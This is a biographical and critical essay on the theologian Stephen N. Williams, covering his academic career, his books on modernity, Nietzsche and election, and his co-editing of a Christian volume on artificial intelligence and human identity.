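# Stephen N. Williams: academic career, theological books and work on artificial intelligence

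## Education and academic posts, from Oxford to Belfast

Stephen Nantlais Williams (born 1952) is a Welsh Presbyterian theologian who was professor of systematic theology at Union Theological College, Belfast, until 2017. He spent most of his career teaching in church colleges and writing about modern European thought and its conflict with Christianity. In 2021 he and the paediatrician John Wyatt published *The Robot Will See You Now*, a collection of essays on artificial intelligence and the Christian faith, and he has lectured on AI since.

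Williams's bibliography does not obviously lead to his work on AI. *Williams, Stephen N. 1952-*, his entry in the theological library catalogue IxTheo, gives his birth date as 3 August 1952 and lists the subject headings attached to his publications. "Christianity" ranks first and Nietzsche second. Eschatology (the doctrine of last things), reconciliation and the theory of religious knowledge also rank high, and there is no heading for computing or technology. The Henry Center, a theological research centre near Chicago that gave him a fellowship in 2017–18, described his interest in AI as relatively new but continuous with his other interests. Williams's own explanation started from transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Transhumanists expect people to take charge of their own evolution, partly by means of AI. Any such plan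 assumes some answer to what a human being is, a question Christian theologians treat under the doctrine of creation.

### Systematic theology and four of its doctrines

Systematic theology is the ordered study of Christian doctrines and of how they fit together. Four doctrines recur in Williams's work:

- Creation is the teaching that everything other than God exists because God made it.
- The image of God is the teaching, from Genesis 1, that God made humankind in his own image, though theologians dispute what the image consists in.
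- Reconciliation is the claim that God has acted in history, through Christ, to restore humankind's broken relation with God.
- Election is the doctrine that God chooses people for salvation or for a task.

The doctrines constrain one another. A theologian's account of what God made human beings to be limits what he or she can say has gone wrong with them, and so what would put it right.

The dispute over the image of God matters most for Williams's later work on AI. Theologians have mainly located the image in human capacities (above all reason), in a function (rule over the other creatures) or in the ability to have relationships. According to the Henry Center, Williams observed that people can now attribute all three to robots. He did not conclude that a robot is human, but his observation poses a problem for theologians who locate the image in reason alone.

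### Oxford, Cambridge and Yale

Williams holds MA degrees in modern history from Oxford and in theology from Cambridge. Both universities normally award the MA a few years after the BA without further examination, so he most likely took two undergraduate courses. He then won a Henry Fellowship. His biography on the website of the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for the study of science and religion, leaves it unclear whether he held the fellowship in Cambridge or in the United States. The Diocese of Connor's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an announcement of a public lecture, places it at Yale. That must be right, since the Henry Fellowships send British graduates to Harvard or Yale and Americans to Oxford or Cambridge.

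He stayed at Yale for a doctorate in the Department of Religious Studies, which he received in 1981. Derek Thomas, another Welshman, recalled Williams's student days many years later, when he reviewed Williams's book on Nietzsche, *The Shadow of the Antichrist*, for Reformation21. Thomas was at a seminary in Mississippi in 1977 when Williams visited, preoccupied with some point in the Swiss Reformed theologian Karl Barth. Williams asked him what place silence has in a Protestant theology, and Thomas wrote in the review that he was still pondering the question.

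The dissertation dealt with early modern thought, including deism. Institutional biographies of Williams give the department and year but not the title, so its exact argument is hard to determine.

Deism is belief in a creator without belief in revelation. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined it as acknowledging one God "without the reception of any revealed religion". Historians often credit Edward, Lord Herbert of Cherbury, who died in 1648, with inventing it. Its enemies thought it a polite name for unbelief, and a preacher in 1670 called it "a new court word for Atheist". This was unfair, since deists accepted a supreme cause of everything that exists.

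Deism interests a student of doctrine because of how much doctrine it removes. A deist can still believe in creation, but if God reveals nothing and does not intervene in history, there is no act of reconciliation through Christ to believe in, and no election. Only what reason can establish on its own remains. Williams later took up the standing of reason against revelation in his first major book, *Revelation and Reconciliation* (1995).

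### Aberystwyth, 1980–91

Williams took up his first chair in 1980, the year before Yale awarded his doctorate, as professor of theology at the United Theological College in Aberystwyth, on the west coast of Wales. His father, Rheinallt Nantlais Williams, taught philosophical theology there and had been principal until that year. Thomas took the elder Williams's introductory course in 1975 and recalled first encountering Nietzsche in it.

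The college trained ministers for the Presbyterian Church of Wales, which grew out of the eighteenth-century Calvinistic Methodist revival. It opened in 1906 in a converted seafront hotel given by the MP David Davies. As the number of candidates for the ministry fell, it also admitted students who wanted a theology degree but did not plan to be ordained. University of Wales Trinity Saint David's *United Theological College, Aberystwyth, Ceredigion*, an entry in a database of biblical art, gives 2002 as the year the college closed. Other accounts give 2003, when the church moved its training to Bangor. Williams had left about a decade before the closure.

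The reference articles he wrote in his Aberystwyth years stay close to the subject of his dissertation. For the *New Dictionary of Theology* (1988) he wrote the articles on deism and the Enlightenment, and on René Descartes, David Hume, Gotthold Ephraim Lessing and Voltaire. All four thinkers bear on the question of what rational standards faith should meet. Descartes looked for certainty by doubting whatever he could, and Hume argued that testimony could hardly ever make a miracle credible. Voltaire was the most famous deist. Lessing, the German dramatist and critic, denied that truths of history could prove necessary truths of reason, which is a problem for Christianity because it rests on events in first-century Palestine.

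Williams also wrote on ethics. One of his first published articles, in the journal *Ethics & Medicine*, discussed the work of Oliver O'Donovan, an Anglican moral theologian. The Henry Center lists nuclear warfare, abortion and euthanasia among his later subjects, and the IxTheo headings include apallic syndrome, an older name for the persistent vegetative state. According to *Stephen Williams, PhD*, a profile from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, a Christian research centre in Illinois, he served on the editorial board of *Ethics & Medicine* and spoke at the centre's inaugural conference in 1994. He had been arguing about medical technology and the worth of a human life for at least two decades before he turned to intelligent machines. This seems to have prepared him more directly for the AI work than his books on intellectual history did, though his biographers give it less space.

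### The Whitefield Institute, 1991–94

In 1991 Williams left Aberystwyth for the Whitefield Institute in Oxford, where he spent three years. The Diocese of Connor's short biography omits this post, but the Faraday Institute includes it as his only one outside Presbyterian colleges.

The Whitefield Institute, whose founding director David Cook taught medical ethics and theology at Oxford, funded and supported research in theology, ethics and education, according to CBHD's *E. David Cook, PhD*. It did not train ministers. Christian Today's *New Institute for Christian Ethics to Open in Cambridge* adds that it supplied lectures and analysis for churches and the media. In 2006 the institute changed its name to the Kirby Laing Institute for Christian Ethics and moved to Cambridge, where it joined Tyndale House (2020), a centre for biblical research.

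Williams joined the Whitefield Institute in 1991, according to his biography, but Christian Today dates the institute's work from 1993. The article was about the institute's successor and may have been imprecise about the institute's origins, or the institute may have existed for a while before its public work began. Nothing in Williams's record suggests that he was anywhere else in 1991 and 1992.

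### Union Theological College, Belfast, 1994–2017

Williams's longest post was the chair of systematic theology at Union Theological College, the seminary of the Presbyterian Church in Ireland. The church opened its first college in 1853, in the Belfast building that Union still occupies, and a second, Magee College, in Londonderry in 1865. Magee's theology department moved to Belfast in 1978 and merged with the college there to form Union. The professors also form a faculty that can award postgraduate degrees under a royal charter of 1881.

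Most of Williams's students there were probably not training for the ministry. The college also taught theology students from Queen's University Belfast until 2021. In his final year, according to the Presbyterian Church in Ireland's *Annual Reports* (2017), it had 25 students for the ministry, 157 Queen's undergraduates and 30 Queen's postgraduates. Williams also supervised doctoral research. *About KLC*, a page from the Kirby Laing Centre, the successor to the Whitefield Institute, mentions one of his students, Andrew Campbell. Campbell's 2017 thesis was on nonviolent atonement, the attempt to explain how Christ's death reconciles people to God without making violence God's instrument.

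The Presbyterian Church in Ireland's *Draft Daily Minutes* (2017) include the full specification for Williams's successor. The church wanted someone who could provide research-led teaching "in keeping with the theological position" of the church and help to form its future ministers. The new professor had to be a minister or eligible to become one, and had to subscribe to the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Reformed doctrine. Williams's own terms in 1994 may have differed in some details, but the minutes do give his title as "Rev Professor". The Confession's third chapter sets out a strong view of election, so when Williams later wrote a book on election, he was teaching in a church with an official position on the subject.

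From 1995 to 1999 he was also general editor of *Themelios*, an evangelical journal for theological students. The Gospel Coalition, the American network that now publishes the journal, gives these dates in its profile *Stephen N. Williams*. He lectured abroad, with a particular link to Poland, and took part in the Irish branch of Christians in Science.

Williams most likely took up the Belfast chair in 1994, the year given by both the Faraday Institute and the Diocese of Connor. CBHD dates it from 1993, but the church's own reports support 1994, since the council that oversees the college thanked him in 2017 for 23 years of service.

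The Henry Center, writing before the event, expected Williams to retire in December 2017, but the church planned for him to retire at the end of the summer. After two rounds of recruitment, the interview panel nominated Michael McClenahan to take over from 1 September. The first round had drawn only four applications, two of which failed to meet the essential criteria. The panel decided that it had put too much weight on academic publications, so for the second round it made a record of research and publication desirable rather than essential.

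The General Assembly, the governing body of the Presbyterian Church in Ireland, said goodbye to Williams on 7 June 2017. The church's *Yesterday at the General Assembly* (2017) reports a standing ovation and a tribute from the Moderator, who told Williams that he had "shaped the thinking of countless students". On the same day, the Assembly set up a task group on the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the Irish constitution that protected the unborn, ahead of a likely referendum on abortion. Most of the group's members sat by virtue of their office. The Assembly appointed only Williams and a Dr Victoria Carroll by name, which suggests that the church respected his views on medical ethics.

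### Honours and a second Henry fellowship

Queen's University Belfast made Williams an honorary professor of theology in 2017, and he is also emeritus professor at Union, according to Christ on Campus Initiative's *Bio—Stephen Williams*. The Learned Society of Wales elected him a fellow in 2018. The society is Wales's national academy and chooses people who have contributed to learning and have a strong connection to the country, according to Cardiff University's *Academics honoured* (2019).

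Retirement from Belfast also freed Williams to go to Illinois, where he held the Carl F. H. Henry Resident Fellowship in the spring of 2018. The fellowship, named after an American evangelical theologian, supports research at the Henry Center, then part of Trinity Evangelical Divinity School. Williams's project was "Transhumanism, Robotics, and the Doctrine of Creation". The fellowship is separate from the Henry award that had taken him to Yale as a student some four decades earlier, which comes from a British and American exchange fund.

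## The books on modernity, Nietzsche and election

The main books Williams wrote before he turned to AI are *Revelation and Reconciliation* (1995), *The Shadow of the Antichrist* (2006) and *The Election of Grace* (2015). In the first two, he examines why modern Europeans turned against Christianity. The third is about election, a doctrine that has long divided Christians. In all three, Williams doubts that better arguments alone would settle the matter.

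### *Revelation and Reconciliation*

*Revelation and Reconciliation* is about modernity, the period and outlook in Western thought, beginning around the seventeenth century, in which human reason and autonomy gained authority over tradition and revelation. According to Clark Pinnock, a Canadian theologian who reviewed the book, Williams first meant to criticise radical theologians such as Don Cupitt, a Cambridge priest who denied that God exists apart from human religious ideals. The book became an argument with two theologians much closer to his own views.

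They were Lesslie Newbigin, a former missionary bishop in India, and Colin Gunton, who taught at King's College London. Both blamed the decline of Christianity in the West largely on a change in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and how beliefs are justified. They drew on Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. Polanyi thought that all knowledge, including scientific knowledge, rests on commitments that the knower cannot prove, and he credited Augustine with seeing this. Polanyi thought John Locke went wrong by ranking what reason can demonstrate above faith.

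Williams (2021) sets out Newbigin's version in the introduction to the second edition of *Revelation and Reconciliation*. According to Newbigin, Augustine had renewed a decaying classical culture by starting from Christian dogma, but Descartes taught Europeans to start from doubt, which Newbigin called "a small-scale repetition of the Fall". People then turned the critical method on one conviction after another, until they had lost meaning and hope and only Nietzsche's will remained.

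Gunton added a step from the German theologian Eberhard Jüngel. Descartes began with the certainty of his own thinking and argued from there to God. This argument made God necessary to human identity, and people rebel against a power they depend on. It also put God at the end of a chain of human reasoning, so a later philosopher could suspect that God was merely a product of human thought, as Ludwig Feuerbach openly claimed in the nineteenth century.

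Williams accepted that the change in epistemology mattered but denied that it was fundamental. He thought the deeper conflict was between belief in human moral self-sufficiency and the doctrine of reconciliation. People who believe they can make themselves good see no need for God to act on their behalf, so they have a motive to doubt any revelation that he has.

Williams began with Newbigin's own sources. Henning Graf Reventlow, a historian of biblical criticism, had documented how early biblical critics treated Christianity as a scheme of moral action. Newbigin admitted that he had learned from Reventlow that a humanistic spirituality ran deeper in modern culture than science did, but he did not change his account of Descartes and Locke. Newbigin also relied on the historian Charles Norris Cochrane for his picture of Augustine, although Cochrane wrote that Augustine blamed the errors of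 classical culture on self-will even more than on faulty method.

Kant's view of morality raises a further difficulty for Newbigin, who thought that atheism was the obvious conclusion once "Nature" had taken over God's role in explaining the world. Western thinkers had also needed God to explain morality. Kant rejected the arguments from nature to God but still held that morality required some kind of God. The success of science therefore cannot explain atheism by itself, because people also had to conclude that morality did not require God.

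Williams then gave Locke, Barth and Nietzsche a chapter each. He defended Locke in "Restoring a Measure of Faith in Locke". Locke made reason the judge of whether something is a revelation, but he accepted truths above reason and believed that Jesus was the Messiah. If someone with Locke's epistemology could remain a Christian, that epistemology is a poor explanation of unbelief. Williams used Barth to argue that the new theories of knowledge in the eighteenth century served a growing claim to human autonomy.

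Nietzsche stated the idea in its most general form. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he traced every great philosophy to its author's "moral (or immoral) intentions" and denied that philosophy originates in a drive to knowledge. Williams did not endorse this outright, but he called his own argument consonant with it.

### Did the moral motive come first?

Reventlow's work is Williams's best evidence because it addresses the order of events. Reventlow argues that a moralised, partly Stoic religion already underlay the rationalism from which deism grew. The examples of Locke and Kant do more to weaken Newbigin's explanation than to establish Williams's. They show that the new epistemology did not force anyone out of Christianity, but something other than moral self-sufficiency may have driven people away.

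Nietzsche is hard to use as support for Williams's claim, because his principle covers every philosophy. It applies to Augustine as much as to Descartes, so it cannot single out modern unbelief. Nietzsche's own life also seems to count against the claim. Williams (1997) wrote in *Dionysus Against the Crucified* that historical criticism of the Bible was largely responsible for Nietzsche's loss of faith. If so, Nietzsche had an intellectual objection before he developed the moral hostility that made him famous. Williams could answer that a moral motive may work unnoticed, but his claim would then be very hard to test against what people said at the time.

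Williams quoted the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that a change of moral temper was the root cause of the modern estrangement from religion. He admitted that a brief study "cannot hope even to get close to demonstrating that point", but he hoped to make it plausible, and he probably did. In an endorsement on James Clarke and Co's *Revelation and Reconciliation* page, the theologian David Kelsey described a more modest thesis, that the claim about reconciliation is "at least as offensive" in modern culture. This is easier to defend because it doesn't require showing which objection came first.

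Pinnock was more impressed by the book's learning than by its result. He noted that evangelicals would find the thesis natural, since they already suspect unbelievers of presenting moral objections as intellectual ones. But he found the ending muted, because Williams had to concede that epistemological problems were real and that the theologians he was criticising also recognised the importance of reconciliation. In the 2021 introduction, Williams partly answers this last point, without mentioning Pinnock, when he complains that Newbigin knew the evidence for a moral explanation but did not let it change his historical account.

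Cambridge University Press published the first edition and James Clarke and Co the second, which Williams described as "largely re-written". The subtitle changed from *A Window on Modernity* to *An Angle on Modernity*. Williams replaced the chapter on Cupitt with one on Gunton, developed from an appendix to the first edition. He rewrote all of the Nietzsche chapter and most of the conclusion, expanded the material on Descartes, and changed little in the chapters on Locke and Barth. Newbigin now appears mainly in the introduction. Williams insisted that the substance of his argument had not changed, and he regretted having left out Hegel and Max Weber.

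### *The Shadow of the Antichrist*

Williams kept working on Nietzsche between the two editions. He gave the 1996 Tyndale lecture in philosophy of religion about Nietzsche and turned it into a two-part article for *Tyndale Bulletin*. He also wrote about Nietzsche for *Ethics & Medicine* that year. *The Shadow of the Antichrist* followed in 2006 and, according to its publisher, Baker Academic, won a *Christianity Today* book award in 2007.

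The article takes its title, "Dionysus Against the Crucified", from the closing words of Nietzsche's *Ecce Homo*. For Nietzsche, Dionysus, the Greek god of wine and frenzy, stood for the joyful acceptance of life with all its cruelty and pain, while the Crucified stood for redemption from life. He thought that Christians had invented a better world to slander this one, and that their morality of compassion grew out of the resentment of an enslaved people.

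In *Dionysus Against the Crucified*, Williams (1998) agreed that Nietzsche's assumptions deserved a challenge, but thought the challenge was "not on target". Nietzsche assumed that God was dead, denied free will and traced morality to physiology, often with little argument. But he had also written in *The Gay Science* that taste, rather than reasons, now decided the case against Christianity. A reader who finds humility and pity repulsive will not find them attractive on learning that God probably exists. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche even remarked that a proof of the Christian God would make that God harder to believe in. Williams made the same point in his book on Nietzsche, writing that exposing faulty presuppositions "will not take us to the heart of Nietzsche's anti-Christianity" (quoted in Derek Thomas's review for Reformation21).

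Williams therefore asked what Nietzsche wanted, and answered that it was joy. Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Nietzsche had admired in his youth, held that compassion, or sharing in other people's suffering, is the only source of moral action. Anyone who loves people in this way will always find suffering to share, so Nietzsche concluded that compassion destroys joy and, roughly speaking, chose joy instead.

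*Thus Spoke Zarathustra* shows the drawback of that choice. Its hero, Zarathustra, finds love and joy together only in eternal recurrence, the thought that everything that happens will happen again, endlessly. He embraces this thought alone. It also troubles him, because the petty people he hoped humanity would leave behind will recur too. Williams took this as a sign that Nietzsche had no way to combine joy with love for actual human beings.

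Christianity has an obvious problem here as well, since the Jesus of the gospels is a man of sorrows. Williams replied that the gospels mainly cover the period between Jesus's baptism and his death, when he was on his way to deal with human sin, and that his joy in his Father came before and after that period. Williams also thought Christians had invited some of Nietzsche's contempt by often presenting a God who was true and good but showed no sign of beauty or joy. He described his discussion as "massively concessionary" because he had let Nietzsche set the terms.

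According to Thomas's summary for Reformation21, Williams argued in the book that Nietzsche lacked a robust understanding of the Christian theology of creation, including the renewal of creation at the end. Nietzsche saw a religion that began with sin and ended with escape. But if God made the world and called it good, Christians have reason to enjoy it, and redemption restores the world instead of replacing it. David Mills, reviewing the book for Christianity Today, added that Williams found the churches weak in practising this doctrine. Nietzsche could therefore have misunderstood Christian teaching and still have described many Christians accurately. Mills wished that Williams had developed the lessons he drew from this.

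Thomas thought highly of the book but had several objections. He found the chapter on Richard Wagner, the composer whom Nietzsche first revered and then attacked, less useful than it could have been. Williams hardly mentioned the *Ring* cycle, although its hero Siegfried looks like a failed version of Nietzsche's superman. Thomas also suspected that Williams's sympathy for Nietzsche might be the book's weak point, and expected some readers to find the book too lenient. He partly withdrew this objection by asking how else anyone could do Nietzsche justice.

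Thomas's last objection concerned the postscript on truth, where Williams discussed how human language can convey truth about God and why belief in the resurrection excludes rival claims. Thomas noted that this was not a defence of the inerrancy of Scripture and thought it perhaps "an insufficient case". But in a passage that Laura Miguélez quoted in *Books & Culture*, Williams said he was only showing how the logic of Christianity looks from within. He added that faith stands or falls on the testimony to Jesus's resurrection. This is a fair reply to someone who expected a complete apologetic, but it gives an outsider little reason to accept the testimony.

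Douglas Groothuis (2007), a philosopher at Denver Seminary, was much harsher. He complained that Williams did little to refute Nietzsche's worldview, relied on Barth where he should have argued against naturalism, and wrote in a "convoluted, tentative, and annoyingly nuanced style". Williams had explained why he did not make refutation his main task, and his approach seems right for Nietzsche himself. Groothuis's complaint is stronger when applied to Nietzsche's readers, many of whom reject Christianity because they think it false. An appeal to the goodness of creation will not move them unless they believe in a creator.

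The reviewers also disagree about what Williams wrote on Nietzsche and anti-Semitism. Thomas reported that Williams presented Nietzsche as essentially anti-Semitic, whereas Miguélez reported that Williams exposed this as a misconception. Miguélez is more likely to be right, since Nietzsche repeatedly expressed contempt for the anti-Semites of his day.

### *The Election of Grace*

Williams developed his book on election from the Kantzer Lectures, a theology series he gave near Chicago on 8–15 September 2009, according to the Henry Center. Between the lectures and the book, he published a theological commentary on the book of Joshua (2010) with the Old Testament scholar Gordon McConville.

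The main dispute about election among Protestants is between Calvinists and Arminians. Calvinists hold that God chose whom to save without regard to anything he foresaw in them. Arminians hold that God offers everyone the grace to believe and chooses those he foresees will accept it. Many Calvinists also believe in reprobation, an eternal decision by God to reject the others or pass them over.

Williams started with the Bible's stories, in which God chooses many people and groups for many purposes. God chooses Israel both to be a light to the nations and to know him more closely than other nations do. In a review for Princeton's Center for Barth Studies, Jordan Bradford (2016) explained that Williams thought this choice had to exclude others because Christ could not have come into the world without a particular nation and history to prepare for him.

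Williams found a stronger form of election in the New Testament. Acts reports that when Gentiles heard Paul preach at Antioch in Pisidia, those "appointed for eternal life" believed. From this and other texts he concluded, with Augustine, that God predestines some people to life, but not because he foresees their faith. Williams found no passage that clearly teaches reprobation. He held that God calls the others too, and that they are responsible for refusing.

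The riddle in the book's subtitle, *A Riddle without a Resolution?*, is that those who come to Christ do so because God always intended to draw them, yet those who do not come cannot blame God for leaving them out. Williams affirmed both statements and declined to combine them in a system.

He took this approach from Charles Simeon, an Anglican clergyman in Cambridge in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Simeon tested doctrines against Christian experience and distrusted people who made them fit together. A believer knows that she can resist God and would be to blame for it, and also that she can take no credit for her faith. According to Bradford, Williams concluded that Christians need to know how each truth applies to their lives, but not how the two relate. He also drew on Kant's doubts about metaphysics. To infer reprobation from predestination, a theologian has to assume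 a good deal about how God's eternal decisions relate to events in time, and Williams did not think anyone knows enough about this.

Williams was not against systematic thinking in general. Andy Naselli (2009), who reported on the lectures as they took place, recorded him saying that the question was where and when it should stop. Williams also used a conversation in which Simeon asked John Wesley, the Arminian founder of Methodism, a series of questions, such as whether he relied on Christ alone from first to last. Wesley said yes to each, and Simeon declared that his own Calvinism amounted to no more than this. The exchange shows how much the two men shared, but Simeon did not ask the question on which they differed, why some people believe and others do not.

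Nicholas Wolterstorff, an emeritus professor of philosophical theology at Yale, pressed that question in Christianity Today's *All Called, Some Predestined* (2015). He thought that a simple inference defeated Williams's position:

1. People have faith because God predestined them to have it.
2. God did not predestine everyone to have faith.
3. Therefore those who lack faith lack it because God did not predestine them to have it.

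If the conclusion holds, faith was never a real possibility for them. Wolterstorff accused Williams of "halting logic where it suits us". Williams had refused to infer reprobation because Scripture does not teach it, yet he tentatively inferred that no decree of reprobation exists, though Scripture does not teach that either.

Williams replied in Christianity Today's *Letters* (2015) that he often felt he was reading a review of a book he had not written. He said he had explained at length why he did not accept the inference from predestination to life to prior rejection. The New Testament gave him reason to believe both in predestination to life and in a genuine offer to those who refuse it. A genuine offer seems to rule out prior rejection, so predestination to life cannot entail it. He also thought the word "because" changed its meaning between the premise and the conclusion. A lifeguard's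 help may be the reason one swimmer survives, but it does not follow that her absence is, in the same sense, the reason another drowns.

The reply answers the charge that Williams gave no reasons, but his argument works only if predestination and a genuine offer are compatible, which Wolterstorff disputed. If they are incompatible, Williams has shown only that he must give one of them up. The point about "because" is also less helpful when rescue is the only way to survive, since a lifeguard who could have saved both swimmers but chose to save one still has to explain not saving the other.

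The dispute therefore depends on whether the New Testament teaches both things, and Wolterstorff offered another reading. He pointed out that "eternal life" in the New Testament can mean a life with God that believers enjoy now, so the verse in Acts need not concern their final destiny. He thought that God elects people for roles in history and offers salvation to everyone, in which case there is no riddle. Williams did not discuss this reading in his letter, but he admitted that his decision to limit his discussion of election in the New Testament had been very close and possibly wrong.

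Williams ended the book with a long appendix on Barth, who taught that God elected all humankind in Christ but who declined to conclude that everyone will be saved. Timothy Bradshaw, in a favourable review for Regent's Park College, Oxford (2016), noted that Williams had written his doctorate under Hans Frei, a leading Barth scholar. Williams admired Barth but thought Barth had decided to read the whole Bible through Christ before establishing from the Bible that he should. He objected that in Scripture God's election always distinguishes some people from others.

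Calvinists have reason to object to Williams. His church's Westminster Confession states that God was pleased "to pass by" those not elected, and Williams denied that he was bound to believe this. According to Naselli, some attendees at the 2009 lectures challenged him on predestination. Bradley Penner, reviewing *The Election of Grace* for Reading Religion (2016), was surprised to find Williams's view closer to the Lutheran tradition than to the Reformed. Lutherans have traditionally taught predestination to life without a matching decree of reprobation.

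Arminian responses are harder to find. Patheos' *Book Notice* (2015) reported that Williams wondered whether Augustine was right about election while Wesley understood God better. Arminians might welcome the compliment to Wesley, but they would still have to accept predestination that does not depend on foreseen faith. Bradford liked Williams's caution about systems but predicted that Calvinists and Arminians who care about detailed exegesis would almost certainly remain unpersuaded, because Williams moved quickly through the biblical texts and did little to defend his readings.

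## How Williams came to co-edit a book on artificial intelligence, 2015–2021

Williams came to AI through a research project at the Faraday Institute that ran from 2015 to 2018. He took part as a theologian, spent the spring of 2018 on a fellowship about transhumanism and robotics, and then edited a book with John Wyatt, one of the project's two leaders. There is no public account of who invited him to join the project or edit the book.

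### The Faraday project

Wyatt is a physician specialising in the care of newborn babies who became professor of ethics and perinatology at University College London. He led the project with Peter Robinson, a Cambridge computer scientist. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of new religious movements, worked for them as a research associate. Her doctorate was about the "Indigo Children", a New Age idea that borrows the language of evolution, according to *Robots, Humans and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a recording of a public event with her and Wyatt at Theos, a London religion think tank.

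The project was part of "The Science of Human Flourishing", a three-year programme of six research sub-projects funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on science and religion. In *Human identity in an age of machines*, Wyatt, Singler and Robinson wrote that they were especially worried about humanoid robots, which they thought were becoming "virtually indistinguishable from human beings" in appearance, movement and responsiveness. This overstated what robots could do in 2015. Their other worry, about software that simulates compassion and empathy, has proved better founded.

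The leaders set out their plan in a proposal, the University of Cambridge's *Human identity in an age of machines*. They wanted to test the hypothesis that more frequent and intense contact with intelligent machines was changing how the public and scholars understand human identity. They had five research questions:

- What do advances in AI do to popular ideas of human nature, as films and novels express them?
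- What do they mean for religious belief in human uniqueness, and in particular for the image of God?
- When a machine simulates human behaviour well, do people learn something new about human nature, or does the simulation just reinforce a materialist view of it?
- If people come to find companionship and love in robots, what will happen to the care of children and of disabled and elderly people?
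- What rules should govern machines that interact with people, and should anyone regulate the creation of human-like robots?

To answer these questions, they planned small-group discussions and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. They meant to approach people in computing, philosophy, theology, neuroscience, social science and regulation. This suited their main aim of getting people in these fields to talk to each other. It was less suited to testing the hypothesis, because interviews with academics can't show whether the public has changed its mind.

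The proposal does not name Williams. The Henry Center reported in 2017 that he had been involved "in recent years" as a Christian theologian, and SPCK's page for *The Robot Will See You Now* (2021) lists him as a participant. He was therefore probably one of the scholars the leaders brought in for discussion, and the question about the image of God was the obvious one for him.

Medical ethics is the most likely link between the two editors. Wyatt had written books on the ethics of life and death, and Williams had published on the same subject. Williams had also lectured at the Faraday Institute by 2017. The two men could easily have met before the project began, but no source records a meeting.

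Several of the book's other contributors already had a connection with the Faraday Institute, some from before 2015. Its list of talks, *Contemporary challenges*, includes Robinson on "Machines in the Image of God" in March 2013 and Noreen Herzfeld, an American scholar of theology and computing, on "Are humans computers?" that July. Vinoth Ramachandra, a Sri Lankan writer who works for an international student mission, spoke in July 2016 about robotics and AI as "secular eschatologies". Wyatt and Robinson both taught on a course at the institute that September.

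### Transhumanism and the Henry Center fellowship

The Henry Center described Williams's fellowship as continuing the work he had begun with Wyatt. The Faraday project therefore seems to have started his interest in AI. The fellowship, which followed his retirement from Belfast, gave him time to pursue it.

His subject was transhumanism, loosely defined as the use of technology to overcome human biological limits. In a 2025 article, *Artificial Intelligence: What is at Theological Stake?*, Williams took a stricter definition from a British and German defence report and called it standard. Under that definition, transhumanists believe both that humankind should eradicate ageing as a cause of death and that humans and machines should merge. Someone could easily believe the first without the second, so the looser definition probably covers more of the people who call themselves transhumanists.

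According to the Henry Center, many people who work on AI have no wish to promote a world-view. Transhumanists do have one, and Williams said that in their hands AI "aims to realize a comprehensive vision". This gives theologians a reason to study transhumanism, but it does not show that AI research as a whole depends on transhumanist ideas.

Williams also thought that theologians should take science fiction seriously. One reason was that much of the technology people now take for granted would have looked like science fiction not long ago. The other was that even fantasies that never come true "express attitudes common in a society" that usually develops technology without the constraints of belief in God. The second reason is better, because many predictions fail and the success of some gives a theologian little guidance about which to prepare for. If a story reveals what people hope for,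 he can examine that hope without forecasting anything.

Williams told the Center that "God alone is the Creator of Persons". His claim did not depend on any limit to what engineers can build, so a more capable robot would not give him a reason to withdraw it. For the same reason, it will not persuade anyone who doubts that God creates persons. He was more cautious about the details, warning Christians against retreating into "default positions" that spare them the work of understanding new technology. He singled out brain science because it affects how people think about mind and embodiment.

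CBHD described the same fellowship as research on how a Christian understanding of creation relates to the philosophies behind AI. Williams's first chapter in the book was about that intellectual background.

### *The Robot Will See You Now*

An undated author note from Theos describes Williams as "currently co-editing a volume on Christianity and AI". It also lists him as an honorary professor at Queen's University Belfast, a title he received in 2017, so it must have been written between then and 2021. SPCK, a British Christian publisher, published the book on 15 July 2021.

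In their introduction to *The Robot Will See You Now*, the editors trace the book to the Faraday project and acknowledge additional money from the Quo Vadis Institute, a Christian institute in Salzburg. They write for lay readers and admit that they left some topics out. The book has no chapter on law, for example, and no separate chapter on military uses of AI, although Herzfeld discusses AI weapons in hers. Robinson gives an opening overview of the technology, and fourteen chapters follow in three parts.

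Part 1 covers culture and history. Christina Bieber Lake and Crystal Downing write about science fiction and cinema, and Wyatt discusses how readily people describe themselves in the language of computing, as "hardwired" or short of bandwidth. In the chapter on Asian approaches, Ramachandra argues that Shinto attaches little importance to the distinction between natural and artificial things. He thinks this helps explain why the Japanese public has welcomed robots without the fears typical of Western science fiction. He also observes that Buddhist ethicists, who regard the enduring self as an illusion, do not seem troubled by whether a robot could have a self.

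Ramachandra's examples complicate the Faraday project's hypothesis. If people respond to robots according to what they already believe about nature and the self, robots alone cannot explain a change in how people understand humanity. In the West, older beliefs about mind and matter may have caused much of that change before robots arrived.

The theologian Robert Song makes a related argument in *Robots, AI and human uniqueness*, one of the theological chapters in Part 2. He claims that Christians need not fear for human identity, even if robots someday match human intelligence. In his view, humans can never lose the calling that God gave them in Genesis. He sees the danger in naturalist materialism, the belief that human beings are nothing but matter, which he thinks makes the project of building human-like intelligence seem plausible. Williams later disputed part of this argument. Herzfeld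 and Victoria Lorrimar also wrote for Part 2, and Lorrimar asks whether "craftsmanship" describes the human task in creation better than the traditional "stewardship".

Part 3 covers uses of AI. Andrew Graystone writes about sex technology, Nigel Cameron about work, Andrzej Turkanik about art, and Wyatt about health and social care. Williams and Nathan Mladin wrote the last chapter, on surveillance capitalism.

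### Williams's three chapters

Williams wrote two chapters alone and one with Mladin. One of the *Member Reviews* on NetGalley, a website that supplies advance copies of books, summarises the arguments of all three.

In "Behind artificial intelligence", Williams describes the social and political thought that led to AI. The reviewer liked his suggestion that if the mathematician Alan Turing is the father of AI, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes is its grandfather. In his 2025 article, Williams credited the "grandfather" label to the philosopher John Haugeland.

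Hobbes has a good claim to it. He held that reasoning is the adding and subtracting of ideas, and if that is right, a machine that calculates could in principle reason. He was also a materialist. He opened *Leviathan*, his book on political authority, by comparing the heart to a spring and the state to an artificial man, so he is a natural starting point for a chapter about both politics and machines. But he could have anticipated AI without influencing the people who built it. To show influence, a historian would have to trace how his idea reached them.

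"What is it to be a person?" begins with vocation, meaning God's calling of humanity and of each individual. According to NetGalley's reviewer, Williams held that this calling is inherently personal and that an AI cannot take it over.

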